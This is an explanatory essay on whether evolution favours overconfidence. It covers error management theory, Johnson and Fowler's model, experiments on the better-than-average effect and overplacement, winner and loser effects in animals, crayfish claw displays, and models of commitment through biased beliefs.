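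They then showed that behaviour is a poor guide to the beliefs behind it. An agent can become more inclined to avoid the costly error because it thinks the dangerous situation is more likely, thinks the costs are more unequal, or is more certain that they are unequal at all. One of these beliefs can even shift in the opposite direction, provided that the others shift enough to compensate.

Johnson and Fowler acknowledge a version of the problem in their supplement, where they note that overrating oneself by a fixed amount leads to the same decisions as underrating one's opponent by that amount. They put the bias in self-assessment based on evidence from outside the model, since psychologists had found that people's views of themselves tend to be biased.

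McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory needs to assume that something prevents accurate beliefs. People tend to hear an approaching sound as arriving sooner than it will, and being ready too early is safer than being ready too late. But a listener with an accurate estimate could also get ready early. An estimate biased towards early arrival is better only if accurate estimates are unavailable.

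McKay and Efferson offered two possible constraints without endorsing either. The wiring for Bayesian inference might require too many resources, or doing well in one domain might make the brain do worse in others. The second fits poorly with the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind is a set of specialised modules that selection can improve separately.

### The reply from limited brains

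Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error*, replied in the same issue as Marshall and colleagues. With Haselton and Fowler among its authors, the article defended both error management theory and the overconfidence model. It accepts that an animal able to estimate costs and probabilities accurately could manage its errors through cautious or bold policies. It then lists reasons why a biased belief might be the best design available:

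- An animal rarely knows the chances and consequences of each error, and working them out is demanding and prone to mistakes.
- A biased belief may be cheaper to build and run, and may allow faster decisions.
- It may be easier to evolve, because it can make use of mental machinery that already exists.
- A better design may lie across a "fitness valley". If the intermediate steps leave animals worse off, selection stops the population from crossing, and it stays with the best design nearby.

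Johnson and Fowler call overconfidence a shortcut, and their supplement describes the calculation it avoids. Besides the stakes and the rival's likely choice, a contestant that calculated fully would need to know its own chance of winning given what it sees, and how its perception errors are distributed. An animal such as a stag seems unlikely to know all this.

Limits on information, speed and processing favour a shortcut over a full calculation, but they do not favour a false shortcut over an accurate one. The accurate contestant in the table above also uses a shortcut, based on its own strength, a look at the rival and an inherited allowance of ε. The overconfident contestant uses the same information, with an inherited bias of ε instead of the allowance. Selection could set the allowance just as it sets the bias.

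Within the model, the fitness valley doesn't explain why selection would favor a false belief over a lower threshold either. A small increase in the allowance changes the same decisions as a small increase in *k* and brings the same gain, so selection can raise either one wherever it can raise the other. A valley could exist in a real brain, but that would require evidence of where it is.

The argument from evolvability is stronger. Suppose a species inherited a rigid rule to attack whatever looks weaker, and its members varied genetically in how they rated themselves but not in the rule. Selection could then make them bolder only by inflating their self-ratings. This is possible, but Johnson and colleagues don't show that it is true of any species. Marshall and colleagues suggested that a theory of cognitive bias might have to include this kind of work, analysing how the mechanisms behind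 behaviour constrain it and how those constraints evolve.

Johnson and colleagues also quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's conclusion that people are not Bayesian at all. If so, some constraint probably exists. But a constraint could produce errors in any direction, and the theory works only if people err in the direction that benefits them.

### Where a fixed bias does worse

The two designs stop being equivalent when the stakes vary, because Johnson and Fowler's contestants ignore the stakes. Suppose that a fight costs 1, and that four prizes in five are worth 2 and the fifth is worth 0.2. The average prize is then worth 1.64 times the cost of a fight, which is enough to keep a population with *k* = ε stable against every other fixed bias. With ε = 1, its members average 0.343 per meeting. A newcomer with accurate beliefs who allows for a deficit of 1 when the prize is worth 2, and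 stays away when it is worth 0.2, would average 0.418, or 22% more.

An overconfident animal could also learn to ignore poor prizes, and would then do just as well. But an animal that can respond to the stakes can also compete boldly for rich prizes without believing anything false. Johnson and colleagues mention that small birds feed more riskily as evening approaches, because they must store enough energy to survive the night. A threshold that changes with the time of day explains this easily, whereas an explanation based on false beliefs requires the birds' estimate of the danger to change every afternoon, even if the danger stays the same.

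A false belief can also do harm when more than one decision depends on it. In *Mice Managing Mistakes* (2012), the psychologist Robert Kurzban illustrates this with a mouse that sees cheese on the far side of a trench. She could estimate her chance of clearing the trench, the value of the cheese and the harm from a fall, and jump if the expected gain is positive. Or she could raise her estimate of the chance when the cheese is large, lower it when the cheese is small, and jump if the distorted estimate is above one half. Both methods can lead to the same jumps.

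Now suppose that the cheese is worth 1, a fall loses her 4 and her true chance of getting across is 70%. Jumping is worthwhile only if her chance is at least 80%, so the accurate mouse stays where she is, and so does the mouse who wrongly believes that her chance is 40%. If a cat then appears, and a nearby hole offers a 50% chance of escape, the accurate mouse jumps the trench and survives 70% of the time. The other mouse runs for the hole and survives 50% of the time. The cat comes from Kurzban, but the numbers are only illustrative.

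Combining the two methods is worse than using either alone. A mouse that already takes the size of the cheese into account, and then becomes more optimistic because the cheese is large, counts the size twice and will attempt jumps that lose on average. A contestant that both overestimates its own strength and adjusts its threshold to the prize would make the same mistake.

An animal could keep two estimates of its ability, an inflated one for contests and an accurate one for escaping a cat. But it would then hold the accurate belief, and the inflated estimate would have the same effect as a lower threshold for fighting. A single false belief could efficiently replace several thresholds if every decision that used it needed a push in the same direction. A stag's estimate of his strength might affect whether he challenges a rival, keeps fighting once hurt and stands his ground against a wolf,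 and the same exaggeration seems unlikely to suit all three decisions.

Kurzban allows that a false belief may help persuade others, and the argument changes if rivals respond to the belief itself. When rivals can't see the belief, as in Johnson and Fowler's model, he expects accurate beliefs and suitable thresholds for acting, other things being equal. That seems the better default, though it depends on how brains store and use estimates.

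### Evidence that would separate the two

McKay and Efferson show that an experiment can easily fail to distinguish a belief from a policy. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and guess, after each find or miss, whether the next attempt would succeed. People guessed as if finds and misses came in streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses. Correct guesses of either kind earned the same, so unequal payoffs could not explain this. But every way of guessing earns the same on average when the sequence is random, so someone who knew there were no streaks could have guessed the same way.

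An informative test has to penalize the false belief. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. If the first two are hits, the chance that the next is also a hit is 48 in 98, so an accurate guesser predicts a miss. Someone who keeps predicting streaks will lose money, and a lower threshold for acting can't explain those predictions.

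The same design would work for fighting ability. Experimenters could pay people for correctly predicting whether they would beat a given opponent, with equal rewards for a correct yes and a correct no. Someone with accurate beliefs and a low threshold for fighting would predict accurately and still fight boldly, while someone with a belief bias would predict too many wins. Changing the prize for winning the fight should change how readily the first person fights but not what they predict. Most of the evidence on whether people overrate themselves comes from questionnaires about self-rated ability. These measure belief more directly than fights do, but they seldom show that the same belief governs a fight.

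Animals can't make such predictions, so researchers would need to study a second decision that also depends on the animal's strength, but in which boldness is harmful, as caution is in Kurzban's cat example. An animal that overrates itself should be too bold in both situations, while one with a low threshold for contests should be bold in contests but careful in the second decision.

Even a clear difference in belief can arise without bias. In a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, which McKay and Efferson discuss, men who watched a conversation between a man and a woman saw more sexual intent in the woman than female observers did. Although both groups saw the same conversation, they may have brought different expectations to it, each justified by past experience. Likewise, an animal that has met only weak rivals has good reason to think itself strong. To rule this out, experimenters would have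 to give their subjects the same long run of wins and losses and check whether inflated self-assessments persist.

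## Whether people really overrate themselves

Johnson and Fowler modelled overconfidence as a bias in self-assessment because psychologists had already reported that people overrate themselves. Much of that evidence is the better-than-average effect, the finding that most people rank themselves above the median. In the best-known study, published by Ola Svenson in 1981, drivers ranked their own safety, in tenths, against the other people in the room. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) reports that 77% of his Swedish drivers thought they were safer than the median driver and 69% thought they were more skilful. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites similar findings for managers and college professors, most of whom say that their work is above average.

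Benoît and Dubra show that people don't necessarily misjudge themselves when more than half of a group rate themselves above its median, even though only half can be above it. They complain that researchers had concluded otherwise without arguing for it.

### How most drivers can reasonably think they are above average

In a version of an example that Benoît and Dubra use, there are 2,400 drivers, a third each with low, medium and high skill. Their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20, respectively. Nobody knows their own skill at first, but everyone knows these figures.

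| Skill | Drivers | Cause an accident | Cause none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 470 | 330 |
| Medium | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| High | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| All | 2,400 | 960 | 1,440 |

After one period, 60% of the drivers have caused no accident. Of these 1,440 drivers, 760 are highly skilled, so each of the 1,440 should estimate a 0.53 chance of being in the top third. Each is therefore right to think "I am probably better than most", and a survey would find 60% of drivers rating themselves above the median. The other 40% should estimate only a 0.04 chance of being in the top third. The average estimate across all drivers is exactly one third, as it should be.

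A person's answer to such a survey also depends on how they summarize their uncertainty. Benoît and Dubra imagine a woman guessing her reaction time. She thinks 0.3 seconds is the most likely value, which would put her in the eighth decile of the population. Her median guess puts her in the seventh and her mean guess in the sixth. All three answers are reasonable, and researchers can't tell from a questionnaire which one she gave.

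If a survey asks people to name the single percentile they think likeliest for themselves, 99% of them can choose the top 1% without a reasoning error. Suppose some good news reaches everyone in the top 1% and 98 of every 99 other people. That is 99% of the population, and each of them should think the top percentile very slightly likelier than any other.

There is still a limit to what accurate people can believe, and Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) use it to build tests in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* Suppose a share *x* of a population each think their chance of being in the top *y* is at least *q*. If they are right about their chances, at least *qx* of the population is in the top *y*. Only *y* of it can be, so *x* can't exceed *y*/*q*. When *y* and *q* are both 50%, the limit is 100%. A survey that only counts how many people think they are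 probably above the median therefore can't show that anyone is mistaken.

At most 60% of people can rationally believe they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%. In Svenson's study, 82.5% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. This suggests overplacement if they meant that they had at least an even chance of being in that group, and if they reported their beliefs accurately, which they had no incentive to do.

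### Easy quizzes and hard quizzes

Moore and Healy explain, without assuming that people are vain, why they rank themselves too high against others on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough idea of how she did and a much poorer idea of how others did. Suppose she expected to score 5 out of 10 and finishes thinking she got 9. Her impression is probably partly wrong, so she should lower her estimate of her own score a little towards 5. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from her own luck or skill, which other people don't share, so she should put their scores even closer to 5.

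Let *m* be the score she expected and *y* the score she feels she got. Let *v*_S be the variance in how easy quizzes are, *v*_L the variance in luck and skill between people, and *v*_E the variance of the error in her feeling. Writing *V* for the sum of the three, her best estimates are

own score = *y* − (*v*_E / *V*)(*y* − *m*)

other people's scores = *y* − ((*v*_L + *v*_E) / *V*)(*y* − *m*)

Moore and Healy also print the second fraction in the formula for her own score, apparently by mistake, since it would make her doubt a score she knew exactly. If *v*_S is 4 and the other two variances are 2 each, she estimates 8 for herself and 7 for everyone else. If the quiz was easy and everybody got 9, everybody underestimates their own score by a point and thinks they beat the others by a point. After a hard quiz on which everybody got 1, each thinks they got 2 and the others got 3.

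To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them both for their rank and for predicting scores accurately. On the easy quizzes, people scored 8.86 on average and thought they had scored 8.64. On the medium ones, they scored 5.92 and thought they had scored 5.93, and on the hard ones they scored 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50. As the theory predicts, they overrated themselves relative to others on the easy quizzes and underrated themselves on the hard ones. Moore and Healy found no systematic overplacement overall, even though they had expected their advertisement for people who wanted to play trivia to attract confident people.

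Part of the hard-quiz result may be arithmetic, because a person who scored 0 can only guess too high. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) discuss such effects at the ends of the scale, among others, as sources of the usual finding that overconfidence is greatest on hard questions. They think belief in a general overconfidence bias has persisted because researchers attended selectively to the data. Moore and Healy's theory would also apply to a scale with no ends, but average scores of 0.71 and 8.86 out of 10 are so close to the ends that the two explanations are hard to separate.

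If evolution had given people one general tendency to overrate themselves, it should raise their self-ratings on every task. The reversal between easy and hard quizzes counts against a bias strong enough to dominate people's judgements, but it doesn't rule out a small one that raises self-ratings a little on both kinds of quiz. To detect a small bias, researchers need tests that show no overconfidence when people judge themselves accurately.

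### Betting on one's own rank

One such test uses the fact that accurate beliefs must average out to the truth, as the drivers' did. In *True overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked participants how likely they thought they were to fall in each tenth of the population, instead of asking for a single rank. If each participant spreads 100 points across the tenths, accurate beliefs should give each tenth 10 points on average. Merkle and Weber concluded that rational use of information could not explain the answers.

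In Benoît and colleagues' first experiment, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon saw sample questions from a 20-question quiz. They then chose between winning $10 if they scored in the top half and winning $10 if they drew a blue poker chip from a bag that was half blue. Of these people, 74% bet on their quiz score, which doesn't show overconfidence, because up to 100% could rationally make that choice.

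Two harder bets were more informative. One used a bag that was 60% blue, and the other used a half-blue bag again but required people to reach the top 30%. In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The table gives the results of the two harder bets and of one of the many tests the second experiment allowed.

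| Belief shown | Share who showed it | Most that accurate people could | Share of them who succeeded | Share who should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% chance of the top half | 64% | 83% | 55% | 60% |
| At least 50% chance of the top 30% | 52% | 60% | 33% | 50% |
| At least 80% chance of the top half (second experiment) | 35% | 62% | 58% | 80% |

In all three rows, the number of confident people was within the limit, but too few of them succeeded. The shortfall in the first row could easily be chance, since a sample of accurate people would do at least that badly about 17% of the time. In the other two rows, that probability is below 1%. The second experiment also allowed the averaging test. The students' stated chances of finishing in the top half averaged 67%, while accurate people would have averaged 50%, or just under 52% after allowing for the rounding up that the rule required.

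Some of this may not be overplacement. People like to bet on things they control, and may bet on themselves even when they know the odds are poor. Participants in the second experiment also had little financial incentive to be honest, since overstating their chances by 30 percentage points cost them less than 54 cents on average, compared with $3 in the first. Participants might also have judged their own logical ability correctly but misjudged how well the quiz measured it. And both quizzes were easy (one item asks for the word that goes with "nephew" as "sister" goes with "brother"), so Moore and Healy's theory predicts overplacement on them. However, half the people in the first experiment saw how earlier test-takers had scored, and they bet no differently from the rest.

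In the first experiment, the experimenters also tried to make some participants want to feel superior by telling them that the quiz measured intelligence and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. These participants were no more likely than the others to back themselves, and they did worse on the quiz, averaging 16.6 correct answers against the others' 18. This is one small experiment, but it does not support the idea that people inflate their self-ratings when more is at stake for their self-image.

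Few other studies meet the same standard. Burks and colleagues paid people to name the fifth of the population they most likely belonged to, and also found overplacement. Clark and Friesen found none, and neither did Moore and Healy. Benoît and colleagues concluded that the evidence pointed to overconfidence but left open how common and how large it is.

### Other tasks and other countries

Most of these experiments gave quizzes to students in North America, but a trait that evolved in humans should show up more widely. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, compared Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese, Euro-Canadian and East Asian Canadian participants, varying the subject of the task, what people knew about it and what they could earn. Many earlier comparisons between cultures measured only how highly each group placed itself. Muthukrishna and colleagues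 subtracted each person's performance from their self-placement and found a mixture of underconfidence, accuracy and overconfidence.

The subtraction also matters when comparing men and women, since a group can rate itself more highly because it did better. In the same study, men consistently placed themselves higher than women did, but the results for overplacement were inconsistent.

The evidence that some individuals are generally overconfident is also weak. In 2023, researchers had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. How much someone overestimated their score on one task barely predicted how much they overestimated it on another, with an average correlation of 0.12. The correlation for overplacement was 0.10. Only overprecision was consistent across tasks, with a correlation of 0.68. On the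 weight-guessing task, the fans thought they had 5.4 answers right on average but had only 1.9. Yet they overplaced themselves by an average of only 0.1 of a point, because they expected everyone else to have done almost as well.

### The unskilled and unaware

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated their rank the most, while those who did best underestimated theirs. They concluded that unskilled people don't know they are unskilled. If so, overconfidence would be concentrated among those with the most to lose from a fight.

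But the same pattern can appear when everyone judges themselves correctly. Suppose 100 people of equal skill take a quiz, so only luck separates their scores, and each rightly expects to finish around the 50th percentile. The unluckiest quarter will finish around the 12th percentile on average and the luckiest quarter around the 88th. The bottom group will seem to have overrated itself by 38 points, and the top group will seem to have underrated itself by 38. This is regression to the mean. People with extreme scores have usually had extreme luck, which their self-ratings don't include. Real tests measure skill as well as luck, so the illusion is smaller but still present.

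If everyone in the example also guessed 15 points too high, the bottom group would be 53 points too high and the top group 23 points too low. The graph would then seem to show that only the unskilled overrate themselves, even though everyone had the same bias. Phillip Ackerman and two colleagues argued in 2002 that regression explained Kruger and Dunning's finding, but Kruger and Dunning disputed this.

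Sorting people by one test and comparing their predictions with their results on another avoids this problem, because the luck that put someone in the bottom group doesn't also affect the result their prediction is compared with. The second experiment by Benoît and colleagues allows this comparison, because the students took a five-question practice quiz before they stated their chances and took the real one.

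| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of the top half | Share who finished there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |

Only seven students scored lower than 3. The best group no longer underplaces itself, which removes that half of the Dunning-Kruger pattern here. The other two groups were as confident as the best one, but only 14 of their 36 members finished in the top half. If the students couldn't tell how good they were, that would explain why all three groups gave about the same answer, but not why the answer was 70% when only 54% of all the students finished in the top half. So some overplacement survives the correction among the weaker students. With 67 students and one easy quiz, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

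### The kind that contests need

Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overprecision has the best evidence. Moore and Healy found it more persistent than the other two. They reported that changing how researchers ask the question changes how overprecise people are, but had not made them underprecise. That is no longer quite true, because the baseball fans overestimated how widely other people's scores varied.

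Even overprecision may not always be a fault in reasoning. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2021) asks when being right only 60% of the time on answers people say they are 80% sure of shows that they are irrational. The gap may come from the choice of questions, since sensible people will be too sure of their answers if a researcher picks questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence falls when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject.

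The evidence for overestimation is weaker. In *The three faces of overconfidence*, Collins quotes a review that calls it "thin and inconsistent" because people often underestimate themselves on easy tasks. The most striking evidence for it, reported in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, is that truck drivers keep overestimating how many miles they will cover in a week, even though they repeatedly learn their actual mileage. The same survey mentions chief executives who hold on to their stock options for too long, but a taste for risk could also produce this behaviour. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same point about young people, who seem to take more risks but may be more willing to take them rather than more overconfident.

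Johnson and Fowler's model requires overplacement, and evidence of overprecision can't substitute for evidence of it. Contestants in the model already treat their impression of the rival as exact, so making them more certain of it would not change their decisions, but raising *k* would.

The careful tests do find overplacement, but mainly on easy quizzes, and Moore and Healy's account suggests that it needn't come from a fixed bias like *k*. On their account, an animal that grew strong in a good season would overrate itself against rivals it couldn't see well, because it would credit itself with some of the strength the season had given them all. After a lean season, it would underrate itself for the same reason. The quizzes also leave out information about the rival, which matters most in a fight. Moore and Healy's participants compared themselves with a randomly chosen earlier test-taker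 they knew nothing about, while a stag can look at his rival before he decides whether to fight.

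## How animals revise their own fighting ability after winning and losing

A stag can judge how he compares with a rival from the results of his own earlier fights, as well as by looking at the rival. In many species, an animal that has just won a contest is more likely to win the next one, and an animal that has just lost is more likely to lose again, even though its strength has not changed. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. One explanation is that animals revise an estimate of their own fighting ability after each contest, and they could revise it too far.

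Strong animals tend to keep winning whether or not winning affects them, so experimenters assign wins at random to isolate the effect of winning. In 1989, Bakker and colleagues did this with male sticklebacks, small fish that defend territories. Some males met an intruder in their own tank, where the resident usually wins, and others intruded on another male. Each then met an inexperienced male of the same size in a new tank. Of the previous winners, 65% won again, and all the previous losers lost.

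Other species differ in how long winner and loser effects last and whether they occur at all. Graham (2021) reports in *Honest and Dishonest Communication in Crayfish* that a crayfish's fight alters its later fights for one to six hours. But *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects* found, in 480 staged contests between fish, that a win or loss from a month earlier still mattered. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* found almost no winner or loser effect. Benelli, Desneux and colleagues (2015) report in *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* that olive fruit flies became more aggressive after two contests whether they had won or lost them.

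A 2024 meta-analysis by Yan and colleagues found no general rule about whether winning or losing has the stronger effect, which varies by species. Biologists had long assumed that losing does, a view that goes back to reviews such as Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006).

### Self-assessment, cues and changes in the body

An animal might lower its estimate of itself after a defeat. Or it might smell or behave differently, so that rivals treat it as weak even if its own estimate hasn't changed. Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof discussed both possibilities in a 2006 review. Fighting can also injure or exhaust an animal, or change its hormones. A hurt animal is weaker for a while, and researchers who match contestants only by size may mistake this weakness for a loser effect.

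Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, add that a win might change an animal's rules for behaving, for instance by lowering its decision threshold, without changing its estimate of its own fighting ability.

In the 480 fish contests, fish that had lost the day before were less likely to start a display or an attack, which is hard to explain if the only difference was in how rivals treated them. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, previous winners were more likely than losers to set out when they faced a rival, but not when they faced a juvenile or an empty cylinder. If defeat had only tired the losers, they should have held back in every case. This evidence against tiredness is weak, however, because the gap between winners and losers was not significantly larger with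 a rival than with an empty cylinder.

*Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* found that an animal's response to a win or loss depended on its hormone levels beforehand. The changes in those levels afterwards did not differ systematically between winners and losers, so hormones do not seem to affect the response simply by rising after a win and falling after a loss.

### How far an accurate animal should revise

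Accurate learning alone can produce both effects. Suppose half the animals in a population are strong and win 75% of their fights, the other half are weak and win 25%, and none knows which type it is. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak animals, 75 strong and 25 weak ones win their first fight. A winner should therefore put its chance of being strong at 75%, and its chance of winning again at 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

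| Record so far | Chance of being strong | Chance of winning the next fight |
|---|---|---|
| No fights | 50% | 0.50 |
| One win | 75% | 0.625 |
| One loss | 25% | 0.375 |
| Two wins | 90% | 0.70 |
| One win and one loss | 50% | 0.50 |

An animal that put its chances at 0.70 after a single win would have a belief bias, because it would have raised its estimate more than the evidence justifies. One in ten animals with two wins is weak and overrates itself, but this results from chance rather than bias.

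Small revisions can cause large changes in behaviour. With the earlier prize of 2 and injury of −4, fighting an opponent that stands its ground is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. A second win raises an animal's estimate by only 0.075, but that is enough to make it fight when one win was not. Likewise, all the defeated sticklebacks could have lost again because their estimates fell just below the level at which fighting was worthwhile.

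The way those fights were staged gives some reason to suspect bias. The losers had been intruders in another male's tank, where even a strong male would often lose, so the defeat was weak evidence of their strength. A stickleback that allowed for this would have lowered his estimate of his own ability only slightly. But the experiment can't show whether the losers lowered their estimates too far or simply gave up readily, because their behaviour alone doesn't reveal what they believed.

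Perkes and Laskowski extended the reasoning to simulated animals whose size varied continuously from 1 to 100. Each animal was unsure of its own size but could judge its opponent's size fairly well, and it tried harder when it thought it was more likely to win. Size counted for 70% of its performance and effort for 30%. After each fight, it revised its estimate of its size by Bayes' rule.

Suppose an animal of size 50 comes to think its size is 60. Under the model's formulas, it estimates a 78% chance of beating a rival of size 50, puts in effort to match that estimate, and wins about 81% of the time if the rival judges both sizes correctly. Its estimate of its chances is nearly right because the mistake about its size makes it try harder. Effort carries no penalty in this model, so the result doesn't show that selection would favour the mistake.

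The simulated animals also reacted more strongly to recent fights. Those that lost and then won rated themselves higher than those that won and then lost. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the same evidence does not matter, but here the order of the fights changed the evidence. An animal tries less hard after a loss and harder after a win, so a win after a loss is stronger evidence of high ability, and a loss after a win is stronger evidence of low ability.

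A staged win still slightly inflated the animals' average estimates of their own fighting ability after 100 further contests. But simulated experiments with moderate sample sizes and some intervening fights usually failed to detect any effect on who won. Some effects that appeared short-lived in real studies may therefore have lasted longer than the researchers could measure.

### When selection favours a loser effect

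*On the evolution of pure winner and loser effects* (Mesterton-Gibbons, 1999) models contests in which animals either compete or yield, and a win or loss can change how they rate their own fighting ability. In this model, a loser effect can evolve alone, but a winner effect can evolve only alongside a loser effect.

The two-type example suggests a reason, although it is much simpler than his model. If an injury lowers an animal's payoff by 1.5 instead of 4, fighting is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above about 0.43. An inexperienced animal fights, and still fights after a win, but gives up after a loss, so there is a loser effect but no winner effect. If an injury lowers the payoff by 4, an inexperienced animal won't fight an opponent that stands its ground, so it never gets the wins that would make it bolder.

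In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) modelled strong and weak animals that keep track of their wins but don't know whether they are strong or weak. They predicted that young animals should be highly aggressive, because by fighting they learn how strong they are and perhaps win a prize. Young animals should also react strongly to defeat. Older animals have a better idea of their strength, and should respond more to victories than to losses.

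Experimental support for this prediction is mixed. In Oldham, Camerlink and colleagues' *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* (2020), losing affected pigs more than winning did, as predicted for young animals. But in the burying beetles, neither a male's age nor his social experience affected the outcome of his first or second contest.

Animals may also evolve to learn from fights without explicitly estimating their own strength. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated 2,000 groups of eight animals that became more or less aggressive according to the rewards and penalties of earlier encounters. Selection acted on how quickly they learned and how much they generalised from one opponent to others. This generalising produced winner and loser effects,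 because an animal that had often lost to its groupmates also held back against strangers.

Loser effects were strongest when only the top-ranked animal gained from its rank but most offspring were shared equally among the survivors. Weak animals then did best by giving up early and avoiding injury. When the benefits rose steadily with rank, weak animals kept competing and loser effects were weaker. A defeat is just as informative about strength in either case, so the difference must partly reflect what the animals stood to gain. An animal that gives up easily after a loss therefore needn't rate its own fighting ability especially low.

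### Crayfish that escalate as if they were strong

Angilletta, Kubitz and Wilson (2019), in *Self-deception in nonhuman animals*, tested whether animals act on an inflated view of their own strength. They studied male *Cherax dispar* crayfish, which display their claws before fighting. A large claw may contain little muscle, and ASU News' *Animals can also lie to themselves?* (2019) reports that strength varied about tenfold among these crayfish.

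Angilletta and his co-authors used game theory to predict how crayfish would escalate fights. Crayfish that know their own strength should escalate according to how it compares with the strength they expect in their opponent. Those that know only their own size should escalate according to how the size of their claws compares with their opponent's. The experimenters then staged encounters between 20 males and 77 opponents, all of known size and strength.

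The crayfish escalated according to relative claw size. Males that were weak for their size escalated less often than other males, but far more often than expected if they knew their own strength.

A crayfish that can judge its strength only by the size of its claws is ignorant rather than self-deceived. It would also sometimes underrate itself, as would a male whose claws are strong for their size. But according to ASU News, crayfish should know how strong they are because they use their claws to catch prey and deter predators. If they know this and don't use it in contests, that is closer to self-deception. The experiment observed them only in contests, so it can't show what they know.

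The weak males might instead have been bluffing. Their rivals could see the size of a claw but not the muscle inside it, so a male with large claws had reason to be bold even if he knew he was weak. Angilletta and his co-authors' model of self-aware crayfish predicted less aggression than the weak males showed, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the model gave the right values to winning and injury. A lower decision threshold is a less likely explanation on its own, because it would make weak males bolder but wouldn't explain why they escalated according to claw size.

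Offering the males prey that only a strong claw can open could separate these explanations. A male that overrates his claws should waste effort on the prey, while a bluffer should leave it alone.

The finding may not extend to other crayfish species. Graham, whose dissertation Angilletta supervised, staged 97 encounters between virile crayfish. The strongest male claw pinched with 31 newtons of force, while others of similar size produced between 3.5 and 12. Yet virile crayfish largely ignored claw size and escalated according to relative body size, which was also the best predictor of who won.

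*Distinguishing between unreliability and dishonesty (2021)* found that claw size was also a poor predictor of claw strength in two other groups of crayfish: three stream-dwelling species that fight routinely and three burrowing species that don't fight. Large, weak claws therefore did not necessarily evolve to deceive rivals, and an animal with them is not necessarily deceiving itself.

### Close matches in tennis and chess

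Tennis provides something close to the stickleback experiment. Page and Coates looked at professional players of similar rank after a tie-break so close that either could easily have won. Among men, the winner of the tie-break tended to do better afterwards. Women showed no such pattern, according to ANZ Bluenotes (2017), a bank's online magazine. Coates attributes the effect to testosterone, but match results can't show whether hormones caused it.

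Accurate learning is a poor explanation here because professionals already know a great deal about their own ability. A player who has won 500 of 1,000 matches against similar opponents should raise her estimate of her chances from 50% to about 50.05% after one more win. If a narrow tie-break noticeably affects a player, she must be overreacting to it, or it must be changing her body or effort or discouraging her opponent.

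*Game, Set, and Match (2015)*, a working paper on more than 100,000 professional matches, found that each additional win in a player's last ten matches raised the chance of winning the next by 3.1 percentage points for men and 3.3 for women. However, the players were not necessarily evenly matched, and a player with several recent wins may actually have improved. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* found no clear winner or loser effect for most players.

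Some of the advantage may come from how opponents react. The news site Inverse reports a study of 5.2 million observations from chess tournaments and 117,762 from professional tennis, in which people performed worse against opponents who were rising in rank. This may be partly because rising players are stronger than their current rank suggests. But if opponents also become discouraged, a player could benefit from a winning streak without raising his estimate of his own ability.

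## Biased beliefs that change how opponents behave

Overconfidence could benefit an individual if opponents could see it and backed down as a result. In Johnson and Fowler's model, opponents can't see it. To study biases that opponents can see, economists use indirect evolution, an approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992.

In the Hawk-Dove game an animal inherits a behaviour, whereas in a model of indirect evolution it inherits a belief or preference and chooses the action that seems best in light of it. Its opponent does the same, taking into account whatever it knows about the first animal's belief or preference. Selection then favours types according to the fitness the two actions actually produce, not the fitness the animals expected.

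### Two rivals choosing their effort

Suppose two rivals each choose an effort, *x*_i and *x*_j, and player *i* earns *x*_i(6 − *x*_i − *x*_j). Each unit of effort returns 6 minus the total effort of both sides, so a rival's effort makes one's own less productive. Two firms selling the same product are in this position, because the more either sells, the lower the price. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) analyses games of this form, but assumes that a rival's effort lowers one's return by less than one's own effort does. Here the two effects are equal to keep the numbers round, and the reasoning still holds. The numbers below are calculated from the payoff formula, not taken from the paper.

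A player's best reply to a rival's effort of *x*_j is (6 − *x*_j)/2, so two unbiased players each put in 2 and earn 4. If one player overrates her return by 1.5, and her rival knows it, she believes the 6 is 7.5 and that her best reply is (7.5 − *x*_j)/2. In equilibrium, she puts in 3 and earns 4.5, while he puts in 1.5 and earns 2.25.

An accurate player would also like her rival to expect an effort of 3, but announcing it would not convince him. If he believed her and put in 1.5, her best reply would be 2.25, which would earn her 5.06. He can work this out, so he doesn't lower his effort, and both put in 2. The overconfident player, who expects a return of 7.5, isn't tempted to put in less than 3, because 3 looks like the best reply to 1.5.

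A false belief and a lower threshold for acting did equally well when rivals could see neither. Here, an accurate agent does as well as the overconfident one only if rivals can tell that it will press on even when it would do better to ease off. A visible, inherited rule to put in 3 would be enough, because the advantage comes from commitment, and a false belief is one way to be committed.

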